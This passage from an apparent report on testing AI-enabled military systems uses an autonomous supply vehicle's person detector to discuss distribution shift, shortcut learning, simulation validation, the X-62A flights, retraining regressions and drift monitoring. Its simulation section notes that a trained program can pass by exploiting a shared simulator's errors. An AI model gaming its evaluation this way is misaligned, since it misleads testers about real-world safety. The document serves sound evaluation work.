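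Most of these methods need an operational profile, and few programmes have one in a usable form. In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed building the profile as a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the operating area, with their properties and relationships. The main example is a train that must detect obstacles, with entries for track curves, signals, weather and road crossings. The modeller adds the probability of each property and describes how some depend on others, for instance that there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and the tester draws test cases according to those probabilities.

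For the supply vehicle, the model might include the assumptions that 40% of encounters happen at night and that people are more likely to be lying down near the front line. Officers could dispute these assumptions before the trials begin, which is much better than leaving them implicit in a collection of images. The customer could also write the model into the contract, so that the developer and the tester apply the required miss rate to the same conditions.

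Wiesbrock would divide situations into classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any example within a class, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources. For the supply vehicle, testers might not think to separate a soldier lying in tall grass from one lying on a road. It is also hard to estimate how likely each class is, because an army has to guess how an enemy will behave, whereas a railway can count its signals and consult weather records. Testers can vary the uncertain probabilities and see whether the vehicle still passes, but they can't learn from this which probabilities are right.

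An average over the whole model, like overall recall, can hide a group with a dangerously high failure rate, so Wiesbrock would test each group against the limit separately. To show a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 for each of 12 combinations of light, clothing and posture, the army would need 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 trials without a miss. Labelled data on this scale take a long time to collect, so Wiesbrock recommends generating test cases in simulation. The claim then also depends on how closely the simulation matches the field.

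## Test data and simulations that differ from the field

Developers usually collect one large set of images, set aside a random share for testing and train on the rest. Suppose the supply vehicle's developers film people on a training ground at 10 frames a second and set aside a random 20% of the frames for testing. For 96% of the test frames, the frame just before or just after is in the training data, since the chance that both are in the test set is only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). That neighbouring frame was taken a tenth of a second away and shows the same person in the same coat on the same gravel.

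Developers can avoid these near-copies by setting aside whole recordings for testing, but those recordings still come from the same few days on the training ground, with the same cameras, weather, terrain and volunteers. A test set from the same source as the training data measures how well the model fits that source, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a village that nobody filmed.

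Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained and tested on and those it meets in use. If x is an image and y the right answer for it, p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x) which answer is right for a given image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift:

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes, but the right answer for each image does not. A blurred camera causes this, and so does snow.
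- **Label shift:** p(y) changes, but each kind of object looks the same as before. The vehicle moves from empty tracks to a crowded village, for example.
- **Concept shift:** the images stay the same, but p(y|x) changes. This happens if the army decides that the vehicle must now stop for livestock too.

Some shifts are easy to overlook. The National Academies committee listed dirt building up on a sensor and an update to the sensor's software.

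### Backgrounds that give the answer away

Suppose safety staff on the training ground put orange cones near the volunteers. Cones appear in 980 of 1,000 images with people and in 20 of 1,000 images without. A detector that responds only to cones is right on 98% of these images, and would be about as accurate on a test set from the same days. It would find nobody in a village without cones. Training adjusts the detector to reduce its error on the training images, so it can learn to detect cones instead of people, which researchers call shortcut learning.

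For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles taken with synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground by day or night and in any weather. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network that identified the right vehicle in 99.1% of the test images. Shaya then removed the vehicle by blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128-by-128 image, and trained the network again. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time from the remaining border of bare ground, compared with 10% for guessing.

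A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 civilian vehicle types and several scenes. In one of its official tests, the network trains on images from sandstone and bare soil and has to recognise vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Shaya ran this test with three kinds of input, training a separate network for each:

| Input | Held-out images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
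| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better on new scenes without the background, so the background had caused some of its errors. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. This may be partly because the "vehicle only" images were squares 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, so a lot of ground was still visible. The vehicles' own radar signatures may also change with the surroundings.

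Testers can still use the experiment as a model, because it costs little and needs no new images. For the supply vehicle, they could paint over every person in the test images and count how often the detector still reports someone there. They would also have to check that the painted patch doesn't become a cue itself. Shaya checked this by training a network only on the position of the blank square, and it scored 5.2%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

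### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose a second detector has learned the shape of the human body and is also right on 98% of the test images. Developers can't use the test to tell it apart from the detector that responds to cones. The training data don't determine which detector they get, which may depend on the random starting values of the weights. This problem is called underspecification. Many different models fit the data equally well and disagree only when conditions change.

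In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to classify aerial photographs, such as those a drone might take. The networks scored 98.2%, 98.4% and 98.8% on held-out photographs from the same collection, and 84.4%, 88.2% and 91.5% on a separate collection. A buyer would probably ignore the differences on the original collection, but on the new one the weakest network made almost twice as many errors as the strongest. The ranking was the same on both, so the original test gave some indication of which network would do better. The networks also differed in size and design, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of chance in training.

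In Shaya's radar experiments, two networks both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. One had first trained on about 180,000 other radar images. With the vehicles removed, this pretrained network scored 79.2% and the other 73.3%, so it could draw more information from the background, although one might expect the extra training to make it concentrate on the vehicles. It also did worse on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, scoring 16.8% against 22.8%. ATRNet-STAR's developers had found the opposite order, with the pretrained network ahead by 19.5% to 16.5%, and Shaya concludes that the ranking depends on the training recipe. The two networks' MSTAR scores would give a programme no basis for choosing between them.

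Testers can look for underspecification with differential testing, which the Department of Defense describes in its manual on testing AI-enabled systems. They run several similar models on the same inputs and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. For the supply vehicle, the developers could train five detectors from different random starting values and run them on unlabelled images from the field. Where the detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, and testers should label those images first. If all five detectors rely on cones, the method will miss the fault because they will make the same mistakes.

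### A missile seen from another angle

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

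The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, although people sometimes retell it as a laboratory score that fell to 25% in the field. Misplaced confidence is arguably worse than such a fall, because an operator who saw the confidence score would have had no reason to doubt the answer. The account comes from a general's remark at a public event and doesn't include the number of images or the range of conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account can't show which change caused the low accuracy.

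Shaya varied only the angle. He trained the networks on 230 images of each of the 40 vehicle types, taken with the radar pointed down at one angle, and then tested them on the same types at other angles. The figures for matching training and test angles come from images held out of the training set.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
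| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

A change from a shallow view to a steep one was enough to reduce accuracy from 88% to 22%, which makes Simpson's figure plausible.

Another of Shaya's results matters more for armed forces. When none of the vehicle types had training images within 45° of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of their images to types it had seen from that angle in training. An army can photograph its own vehicles from every side but may have only a few pictures of the enemy's newest vehicle. The network would then tend to misclassify the new vehicle as a familiar type, possibly one of the army's own.

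### What independent test data add

The Department of Defense's manual lists four kinds of dataset but requires only the independent test data to represent operational use. The other three may all come from the training ground, so a detector that responds to cones could do well on all three.

According to the manual, the independent set should also draw on existing scenarios, such as those planners use for possible wars, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and grow over time. The programme manager appoints a trusted agent to help maintain the datasets, and the testers must be told how the test data differ in origin from the training data.

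The test set must not share any "common instance" with the other sets. Taken literally, this rules out only identical images. Neighbouring frames from one video count as different instances, and so do two videos from the same training ground. To make the sets independent in substance, the test plan should require different places, dates, cameras and people for each.

Even a carefully built test set has gaps. Testers can stage a rare event, such as a person crawling out from under a parked truck, but only if somebody thinks of it. They can't photograph camouflage that an enemy has not yet introduced. Testers with the right clearances could include classified images of a foreign vehicle without giving the developer access, because the developer never sees the independent test set. But if the model failed on those images, the testers could not show the developer what went wrong.

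The most ordinary difference between test data and the field is location. The National Academies committee gave the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. An independent test set filmed in the same warm months would not reveal this. Under the manual, testers may fill such gaps with synthetic data, but the quality of the evidence then depends on the quality of the simulation.

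### How engineers validate a simulation

The Department of Defense requires three steps before a simulation can support an operational evaluation. In verification, engineers check that the simulation calculates what its designers intended. In validation, they compare its results with the real world. In accreditation, an official accepts the simulation for a particular use.

Validating the simulation of the supply vehicle's brakes is straightforward. The simulation predicts a braking distance of 4.5 metres from 6 metres per second. Engineers measure the real distance at several speeds, on dry and wet gravel, and adjust the simulated friction until the predictions fall within an agreed margin of the measurements. They don't need to test every speed, because braking distance changes smoothly with speed. A model that is right at 4 and 6 metres per second will be nearly right at 5.

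A neural network's output may not change smoothly as its input changes. In the IIHS night trials, one car performed better at the middle lighting level than at the darkest or the brightest. A simulated street that gives realistic results at noon and at midnight may therefore give misleading results at dusk.

A simulation can also look realistic to people but differ from the field in ways that affect a neural network. A driver in a simulator ignores slightly flat shadows, but tiny differences in colour values that a person would hardly notice can add up in a network, as they do in an adversarial attack. A rendering program makes the same small errors in every image, and a detector trained on those images can learn to depend on them.

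Engineers validating a simulation for a detector should therefore compare the detector's outputs as well as the images. They could record 100 real encounters, rebuild each one in the simulation and run the detector on both versions. If the detector misses five people in the real recordings and a different five in the simulation, the average miss rates match, but the simulation can't predict which encounters are dangerous. The result applies only to the detector tested, because another one may respond to different details.

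Reinforcement learning can also favour actions whose results a simulator overestimates, even if the simulator is right on average. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. It usually does this in a simulation because real trials are slow and expensive. Suppose a program chooses among 1,000 manoeuvres, each of which would win a real dogfight 50% of the time. The simulator's estimates of these win rates are right on average but scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The program picks the manoeuvre with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 66%, or 16 points too high. A validation exercise that checked a few dozen typical manoeuvres would have found an average error near zero.

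### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of a competition between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams trained their programs in a common simulation built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then flew against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual reality headset. The program won all five engagements, mainly with very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft flew towards each other.

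The match showed that a learned program could outfly an expert under the simulation's generous rules. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the programs had perfect information about the state of the fight, which no real sensor provides. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations also had no rules against overloading the airframe, and engineers added them before live flights began.

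In December 2022, learned programs from four organisations flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, against simulated opponents. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal (quoted in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023)). Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company's program closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. After pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance, the engineers added this to the training, and the next flights were safer and more precise.

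Accounts disagree on how serious the differences were. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, said that many of the new behaviours that had excited people in simulation were reasons for test pilots to switch the program off. Hefron said that pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an official Air Force article, adds that pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights themselves, held in 2023 against a crewed F-16. Wallin may have been describing earlier sessions, or events that the officials did not count. The accounts agree that winning behaviour from simulation had to change for a real aircraft.

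Nobody has published a score from real flights comparable to the 5–0 result. Hefron declined to give the results of the live dogfights because they are classified, and the programs that flew were later ones from several developers. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, but does not say how many corrected differences between simulation and flight.

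The programme is nevertheless a good example of staged live testing. The learned programs moved from simulation to tests with real aircraft hardware and then to supervised flight. They flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes. An older safety system on the X-62A protected the aircraft whatever the learned program did. According to The Air Current, this system monitors more than 200 limits. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the programs to measure the difference between the simulator and live flight.

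Lockheed Martin reported better transfer from simulation to flight in a more recent project, *Have Remy*, in which students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew the company's missile-evasion program on the X-62A. The company trained the program on billions of simulated missions and said that more than 100 test points had shown "robust sim-to-real transfer", according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). That claim comes from the company's press release, which gives no measure of the remaining difference between simulation and flight. The students also assessed software that monitors how closely a program's flying matches its simulated performance.

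Both projects mainly tested whether a program can handle a real aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Physicists can describe an F-16's turns much more accurately than anyone can describe how villages look through a dusty lens. Success with flight control is therefore weak evidence that a camera-based detector will transfer as well.

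CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Department of Defense provide testers and contractors with common, validated simulation tools, which would save money and make results easier to compare. But if a contractor trains a program in the same simulator that testers later use, the program can pass by exploiting the simulator's errors. The test then measures how well the program fits the simulator, just as a test on a random 20% of frames measures how well it fits the data those frames came from. Testers could keep a second simulator that contractors can't access, or at least withhold some of the terrain and opponents from them.

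### More varied and synthetic training data

Training on more kinds of images can solve this problem when the new images resemble those from the field. Shaya's network scored 90.8% on held-out images after training on the same mix of images, which covered all the scenes and angles in ATRNet-STAR.

Variety in the training images is less useful on its own. With the number of images fixed, a network trained only at 30° recognised 71.0% of vehicles at 45°. When half of its images came from 15° instead, it recognised 63.9%, since it had fewer images from 30°, the angle closer to 45°. A programme with a limited budget should therefore find out where the vehicle will operate before paying for a wide range of training images.

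When real images are scarce, developers can generate simulated ones. In domain randomisation, one of the methods in the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, a simulator randomly varies properties such as lighting, texture and camera position. Developers hope that the real world will then look like one more variation. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) instead uses simulation to let researchers study the effect of weather separately from other changes. It provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, with a detector for each. In two real collections, the place, camera and season usually differ as well, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of weather.

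Infrared images show the limits of synthetic data. Developers have many colour photographs of vehicles but far fewer infrared ones, so they would like to convert the colour photographs to infrared. But an infrared image depends on engine heat, how well each material holds warmth, and the temperature over the previous hours. Two identical trucks, one just parked and one unused since yesterday, can look the same in colour but very different in infrared, and no conversion program can recover that difference from the photograph. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) sets out a sound way to test such data. It uses the converted images only for training, then tests the detector on real infrared images from drone collections that the conversion program never trained on.

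### Measuring the distance between datasets

Testers can also measure how much the test images differ from the training images, and how much both differ from images from the field. The Department of Defense's manual suggests using the first comparison to judge whether a test is adequate. A common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a single property in two sets of images. If 20% of the training images but 70% of the field images are darker than a certain level, and no other level gives a larger gap, the distance in brightness is 0.5. Analysts usually compare the internal features that a network computes, because few important differences are as simple as brightness.

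A large distance between test data and field conditions is a good reason to collect more test data, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model will lose. In Shaya's experiments, the gap to the nearest training angle was the best guide to accuracy, which averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. But the results for a gap of 15° ranged from 37% to 73%, depending on which angles were involved. A contract that accepted any test set within a given distance of field conditions would treat all these cases as equal.

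A detector can also fail when the measured distance between test and field data is small. If a village differs from the training ground only in having no cones, most measures will show a small distance, but a detector that depends on cones will fail completely.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that AI models could not robustly detect when an image was unlike their training data. Testers therefore could not rely on the vehicle to slow down in conditions they had not foreseen.

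The simplest method uses the model's confidence in its best answer and treats low confidence as a warning. The Air Force's missile experiment shows the weakness of this, because the program was confident and wrong. Another method, the Mahalanobis distance, compares the network's internal features z for a new image with their average μ in training, and takes into account how much the features normally vary, alone and together:

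distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. For a single feature with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 has a distance of 3.

Almansour and Tonguz tried six such methods on the network that had fallen from 98.2% to 84.4% on new aerial photographs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph, the methods picked out the unfamiliar one 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a true-positive rate of 95%, their false-positive rates were 83% to 88%. If "positive" means familiar, a monitor that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 83% to 88% of unfamiliar ones. If it means unfamiliar, a monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar images also raises an alarm on 83% to 88% of familiar ones. Neither monitor would be usable on the supply vehicle.

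The methods were fast enough to keep up with the vehicle's camera, which delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds. They took between 0.1 and 4 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor.

Methods that compare a whole group of images with the training data did better. Almansour and Tonguz tested groups of 16, 32 and 64 images, and detection generally improved with group size, though one method was already reliable at 16. Collecting a group delays detection. At 10 frames a second, the vehicle travels about 10 metres in the 1.6 seconds it needs to collect 16 frames, and about 38 metres in the 6.4 seconds it needs to collect 64. Consecutive frames are also much more alike than separate photographs, so a real vehicle may need longer.

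That is fast enough to notice snow, smoke or a dirty lens and reduce speed for the rest of the route, but too slow to react to a person who comes into view 20 metres ahead. A soldier lying in tall grass may not trigger an alarm, since nearly every pixel shows ordinary grass. An alarm also does not mean that the detector is wrong. The aerial network still classified 84.4% of the unfamiliar photographs correctly, so a vehicle that stopped at every unfamiliar scene would often stop unnecessarily.

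## Retraining, drift and the expiry of test results

If the supply vehicle's detector misses people in snow, its developers can collect images of snow and retrain it. The retrained detector may find those people, but the earlier test results came from a different network. Test results can also expire without retraining if engineers replace the camera or the software around the network, or if the terrain or the enemy's tactics change.

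### Change control for ordinary software

Engineers normally manage software changes in three steps. They freeze the version they have tested, so that everyone knows which code the results apply to. When someone proposes a change, they trace which other parts of the program it could affect. They then repeat the tests of the affected parts to check that what used to work still does, which is known as regression testing.

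Suppose a programmer corrects the braking function so that it no longer ignores a score of exactly 0.50. Every other score takes the same path through the code as before, so engineers can limit retesting to the tests around that boundary and a few tests of the whole function. The earlier results for the camera driver still hold. An impact analysis can miss effects, such as changes in timing, so careful teams repeat a wider set of tests. But engineers can see from the code where most effects could spread.

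Freezing a version also works for a neural network. Most current models do not learn in the field, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). A network with fixed weights generally gives the same output for the same input. Agents built on language models are an exception because their memory can change without an update. For the vehicle's detector, the difficulty begins with retraining.

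### Training the same network twice

Retraining on snow images can change every weight in the detector, so testers can't use an impact analysis to show that any earlier image test result still holds. They have to repeat all of those tests.

Retraining could change the detector even without the snow images. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same network five times on the same small photographs. Each version classified about 92% of the test photographs correctly, but two versions typically disagreed on about 8%. Starting every run with the same weights reduced the disagreement to about 6%. When the runs also used the photographs in the same order, it fell to zero on ordinary processors but only to 3.7% on graphics processors, which developers normally use for training. Graphics processors can add the same numbers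 in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

Tiny differences between training runs matter because training is very unstable at first. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that changing a single weight early in training made two otherwise identical runs diverge, while the same change later did not. A programme therefore can't rely on recreating a tested detector from its data and code, and has to store the finished weights.

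Developers can also start from the old detector's weights instead of random ones. Kwok and colleagues found that previously trained networks are far more stable, but two similar networks can still give different answers for individual images. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues updated networks from their old weights, and the new versions still got some images wrong that the old ones had got right.

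### New failures behind a better average

Suppose the old detector fails 500 of 10,000 tests and the new one fails 400. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, and the update looks like an improvement. Comparing the results test by test might show this:

| | New detector right | New detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old detector wrong | 300 | 200 |

The update fixed 300 failures and introduced 200 new ones. Researchers call a new failure of this kind a negative flip:

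negative flip rate = tests that only the new version fails ÷ all tests = 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2%

The two error rates are compatible with any number of new failures from 0 to 400. If the 200 new failures all involve soldiers lying in grass, the vehicle has become more dangerous to them, and troops who had learned when to rely on it would have no warning.

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips (inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights both scored 78.3%, but gave different results on 10.4% of the images. In another experiment, the new network was trained on twice as many images per category as the old one. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but for every 10,000 test images, the update fixed 891 errors and introduced 398 new ones.

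Language models show the same effect. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found new failures in five updates that had raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu calculate the rate of new failures by dividing their number by the number of cases the old version got right, which would be 9,500 in the detector example. A contract that limits this rate has to define how it is calculated.

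An update can also make a model easier to attack without causing new failures on ordinary images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes images that the new model still classifies correctly but that have become vulnerable to manipulation. The red team therefore has to repeat its attacks after retraining.

Conventional regression testing requires every test that passed before an update to pass again after it. Few retrained detectors could meet that standard on 10,000 images, but a limit on average error alone could accept an update with 200 new failures. A more useful rule would limit new failures separately for each group, such as people lying down, and require testers to look for a common cause. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise treats a newly failing test as a reason to inspect the model, not as proof of a fault.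 Its method runs each test in several configurations and keeps every result. The separate results can show that one configuration now fails and another now passes, even if the test passes in three of four configurations both before and after the update.

Developers can reduce new failures during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old network's outputs, more heavily on images the old network had classified correctly. In the experiment with more training images, this reduced new failures from 398 to 285 per 10,000 images but raised total errors from 2,365 to 2,477. That trade-off might be worthwhile if troops have learned to work around the old detector's weaknesses, but it is hard to justify if every miss is equally dangerous.

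When Yan and colleagues trained the same design twice on the same data, averaging the outputs of 16 networks worked better, reducing new failures from 6.44% to 1.70% and also lowering the overall error rate. But it needs about 16 times as much computing, which the vehicle's small computer may not be able to provide. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes mixing the weights of the old and new models, which needs less computing.

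### A new lens or a compressed network

Changes to the parts around the detector can be just as serious. Suppose the detector recognises a soldier lying down only if he appears at least 25 pixels tall. Through the original lens, a prone soldier 0.4 metres high reaches that size at 8 metres, just outside the vehicle's stopping distance of 7.5 metres. Engineers then fit a lens with a wider view, which makes everything appear 20% smaller. The soldier now reaches 25 pixels only at 6.4 metres, and the vehicle hits him at about 3 metres per second. The detector and the braking code have not changed, and the new lens may meet its own specification.

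Compressing the detector for another computer can lower a score from 0.502 to 0.498, so that the braking function discards the detection. The usual comparison with the original detector needs no labels, and it can also put a limit on the compressed version's failure rate. If the versions agree on an encounter, they either both succeed or both fail, so:

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + probability of disagreement

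Suppose earlier trials support a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters for the original detector, and the compressed version agrees with it in all of 2,995 recorded encounters. If those encounters are independent and representative of service, the two versions disagree in at most one encounter in 1,000. Each limit has 95% confidence, so adding them gives a failure probability for the compressed version of at most two in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence. Comparing versions this way saves a lot of labelling after a small change, but not after retraining, when the versions may disagree on several per cent of cases.

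Retraining can also make settings elsewhere in the vehicle obsolete. The braking function's limit of 0.50 suited the old detector's scores, but a new detector might find people equally well and give them lower scores. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that changes in predictions can needlessly disrupt systems built around an earlier model.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or performance after it enters service. For example, snow may fall, sand may scratch the lens, or enemy soldiers may learn to approach the vehicle under grey blankets. A detector that has not been retrained still responds to each image as it did in testing, but it now receives different images.

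Armed forces already have procedures for some changes of this kind. The National Academies committee notes that Air Force units can request emergency reprogramming of electronic warfare systems. These systems typically compare radar signals with a stored library, so engineers can often respond to a new enemy radar by adding an entry. The vehicle's detector has no such library, so developers have to retrain it to recognise people under grey blankets. The committee therefore advised the Air Force to include data, retraining and additional testing in any procedure for urgent updates to AI models.

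### Records, triggers and a way back

The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems covers all these changes in general terms. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, including during test events, and which regression tests are needed. The plans must also use data and model versions to track changes, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. The programme manager must set criteria for when new tests and reports are required after the system enters service.

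Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift promptly. They must also support ways to monitor the system, warn its users or disengage it, and return it to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems occur.

The manual leaves the numbers to each programme. It doesn't say how much drift should trigger a test or how many new failures an update may introduce. For the supply vehicle, the criteria might look like this:

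| Trigger | Required tests |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | All image tests, compared case by case with the old version, then track trials and attacks |
| New lens or camera software | Approaches recorded with both cameras, then track trials of detection distance |
| Compressed detector | Comparison with the original on field recordings, then tests on the vehicle's computer |
| New enemy camouflage | New images and track trials with that camouflage |

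The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists rapid configuration changes as one reason its testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. The manual calls for as much test automation as possible. This helps with image tests when commanders want a quick update, but track trials are still slow.

Going back to an earlier version can undo a bad update, but it won't help against new camouflage that the old detector can't recognise either. The old detector may also be unsuitable for a new camera. The programme therefore needs to record which versions of the detector, camera software and braking function it tested together, and store them all.

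### Change plans for medical devices

Makers of medical devices can obtain approval for some updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises them to submit a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the agency has reviewed the plan as part of the application for the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

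The plan covers triggers for retraining, acceptance criteria and conditions for returning to an earlier version (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer must also check that an update doesn't reduce performance in areas it was not meant to change. Changes outside the plan still require a new application. Other countries may adopt such plans, since an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for doing so (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

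An army could use a similar plan for the supply vehicle. The plan might let developers add training images of new terrain if they keep the same network design and camera. Each update would have to match the old version's recall for every posture and cause fewer than an agreed number of new failures. Teaching the detector to recognise livestock would fall outside the plan and require a full evaluation. The main advantage is that officials set the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the results or depends on the new version.

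Such a plan can cover only foreseeable changes, and an enemy, unlike a patient, will look for unforeseen ones. Criteria based on averages can also hide changes in individual cases, in both medicine and defence. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that a patient's result can depend on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Disagreements between models trained with different seeds were concentrated in particular cases. Test teams could use differential testing to find such cases before they accept an update.

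### Monitoring without correct answers

Once the vehicle is in service, nobody labels its images as they arrive. If the detector misses a person who steps aside in time, the log shows an empty track. False alarms are much easier to notice, because the vehicle stops for no reason. If developers retrain only on the errors that troops report, they will mostly teach the detector to raise fewer alarms, which may cause it to miss more people.

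Monitors therefore usually track inputs, outputs or confidence instead of errors, but changes in these are ambiguous. Suppose people appear in 10% of frames during testing and the detector finds 95% of them, so it reports someone in 9.5% of frames. In service, the figure falls to 4.75%. Either people have become half as common or the detector now misses more than half of them, and the reporting rate alone doesn't show which.

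The new model's low confidence can be a reason to ask a person, but it is also a poor guide to when the old model would do better. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu used the new model's confidence to distinguish new failures (questions that only the old model got right) from other cases. Given one of each, this method picked out the new failure 82% to 85% of the time if they included only questions that the old model had answered correctly. In the field, nobody knows which questions those are. With all questions included, the figure fell to 59% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, partly because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong.

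Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three examples, by 1.8 percentage points. The benefit was limited because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one had got right.

A monitor designed to predict misses may do better. The one in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, 2026) compares the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model and rejects images on which they diverge. On everyday photographs, this raised the detector's recall for people from 64.3% to 84.5% among the accepted images, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in those images, and a vehicle would have to slow down or stop for the rejected ones. Because the monitor relies on the detector's internal features, testers would have to retest it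 whenever developers retrain the detector.

To measure errors directly, the army can have reviewers label a random sample of field recordings, including those in which the detector reported nobody. Suppose they check 1,000 encounters a month and the normal miss rate is 1%, or ten misses. An alarm set at 17 misses would go off by chance in about 3% of months. If the miss rate doubled, it would go off in about 78% of months. But if the normal rate is one in 1,000, an alarm set at four misses would detect a doubling in only about 14% of months. To reach 78% again, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 encounters a month, and a fleet with 100,000 encounters a year has only about 8,300 a month.

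## Combining components and relying on human operators

Trials and monitoring show how often the supply vehicle's detector misses a person. Whether a miss ends in a collision depends on the rest of the vehicle and on anyone supervising it. Engineers normally calculate the risk of a collision from the failure rates of the parts, but the usual methods work best when wrong outputs come from broken parts or mistakes in code.

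### From a failed part to an accident

Safety engineers use several methods to connect faults with accidents:

- **Functional hazard analysis** starts with what the system has to do. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it were absent, wrong or badly timed, and how serious the result could be.
- **Failure modes and effects analysis** starts with the parts. Engineers list the ways in which each part can fail, how often each failure occurs and what it leads to. A brake hose, for example, can leak slowly or burst.
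- **A fault tree** starts with the accident and works backwards through its possible causes. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together.

For rare events A and B, the gates correspond to these formulas:

P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

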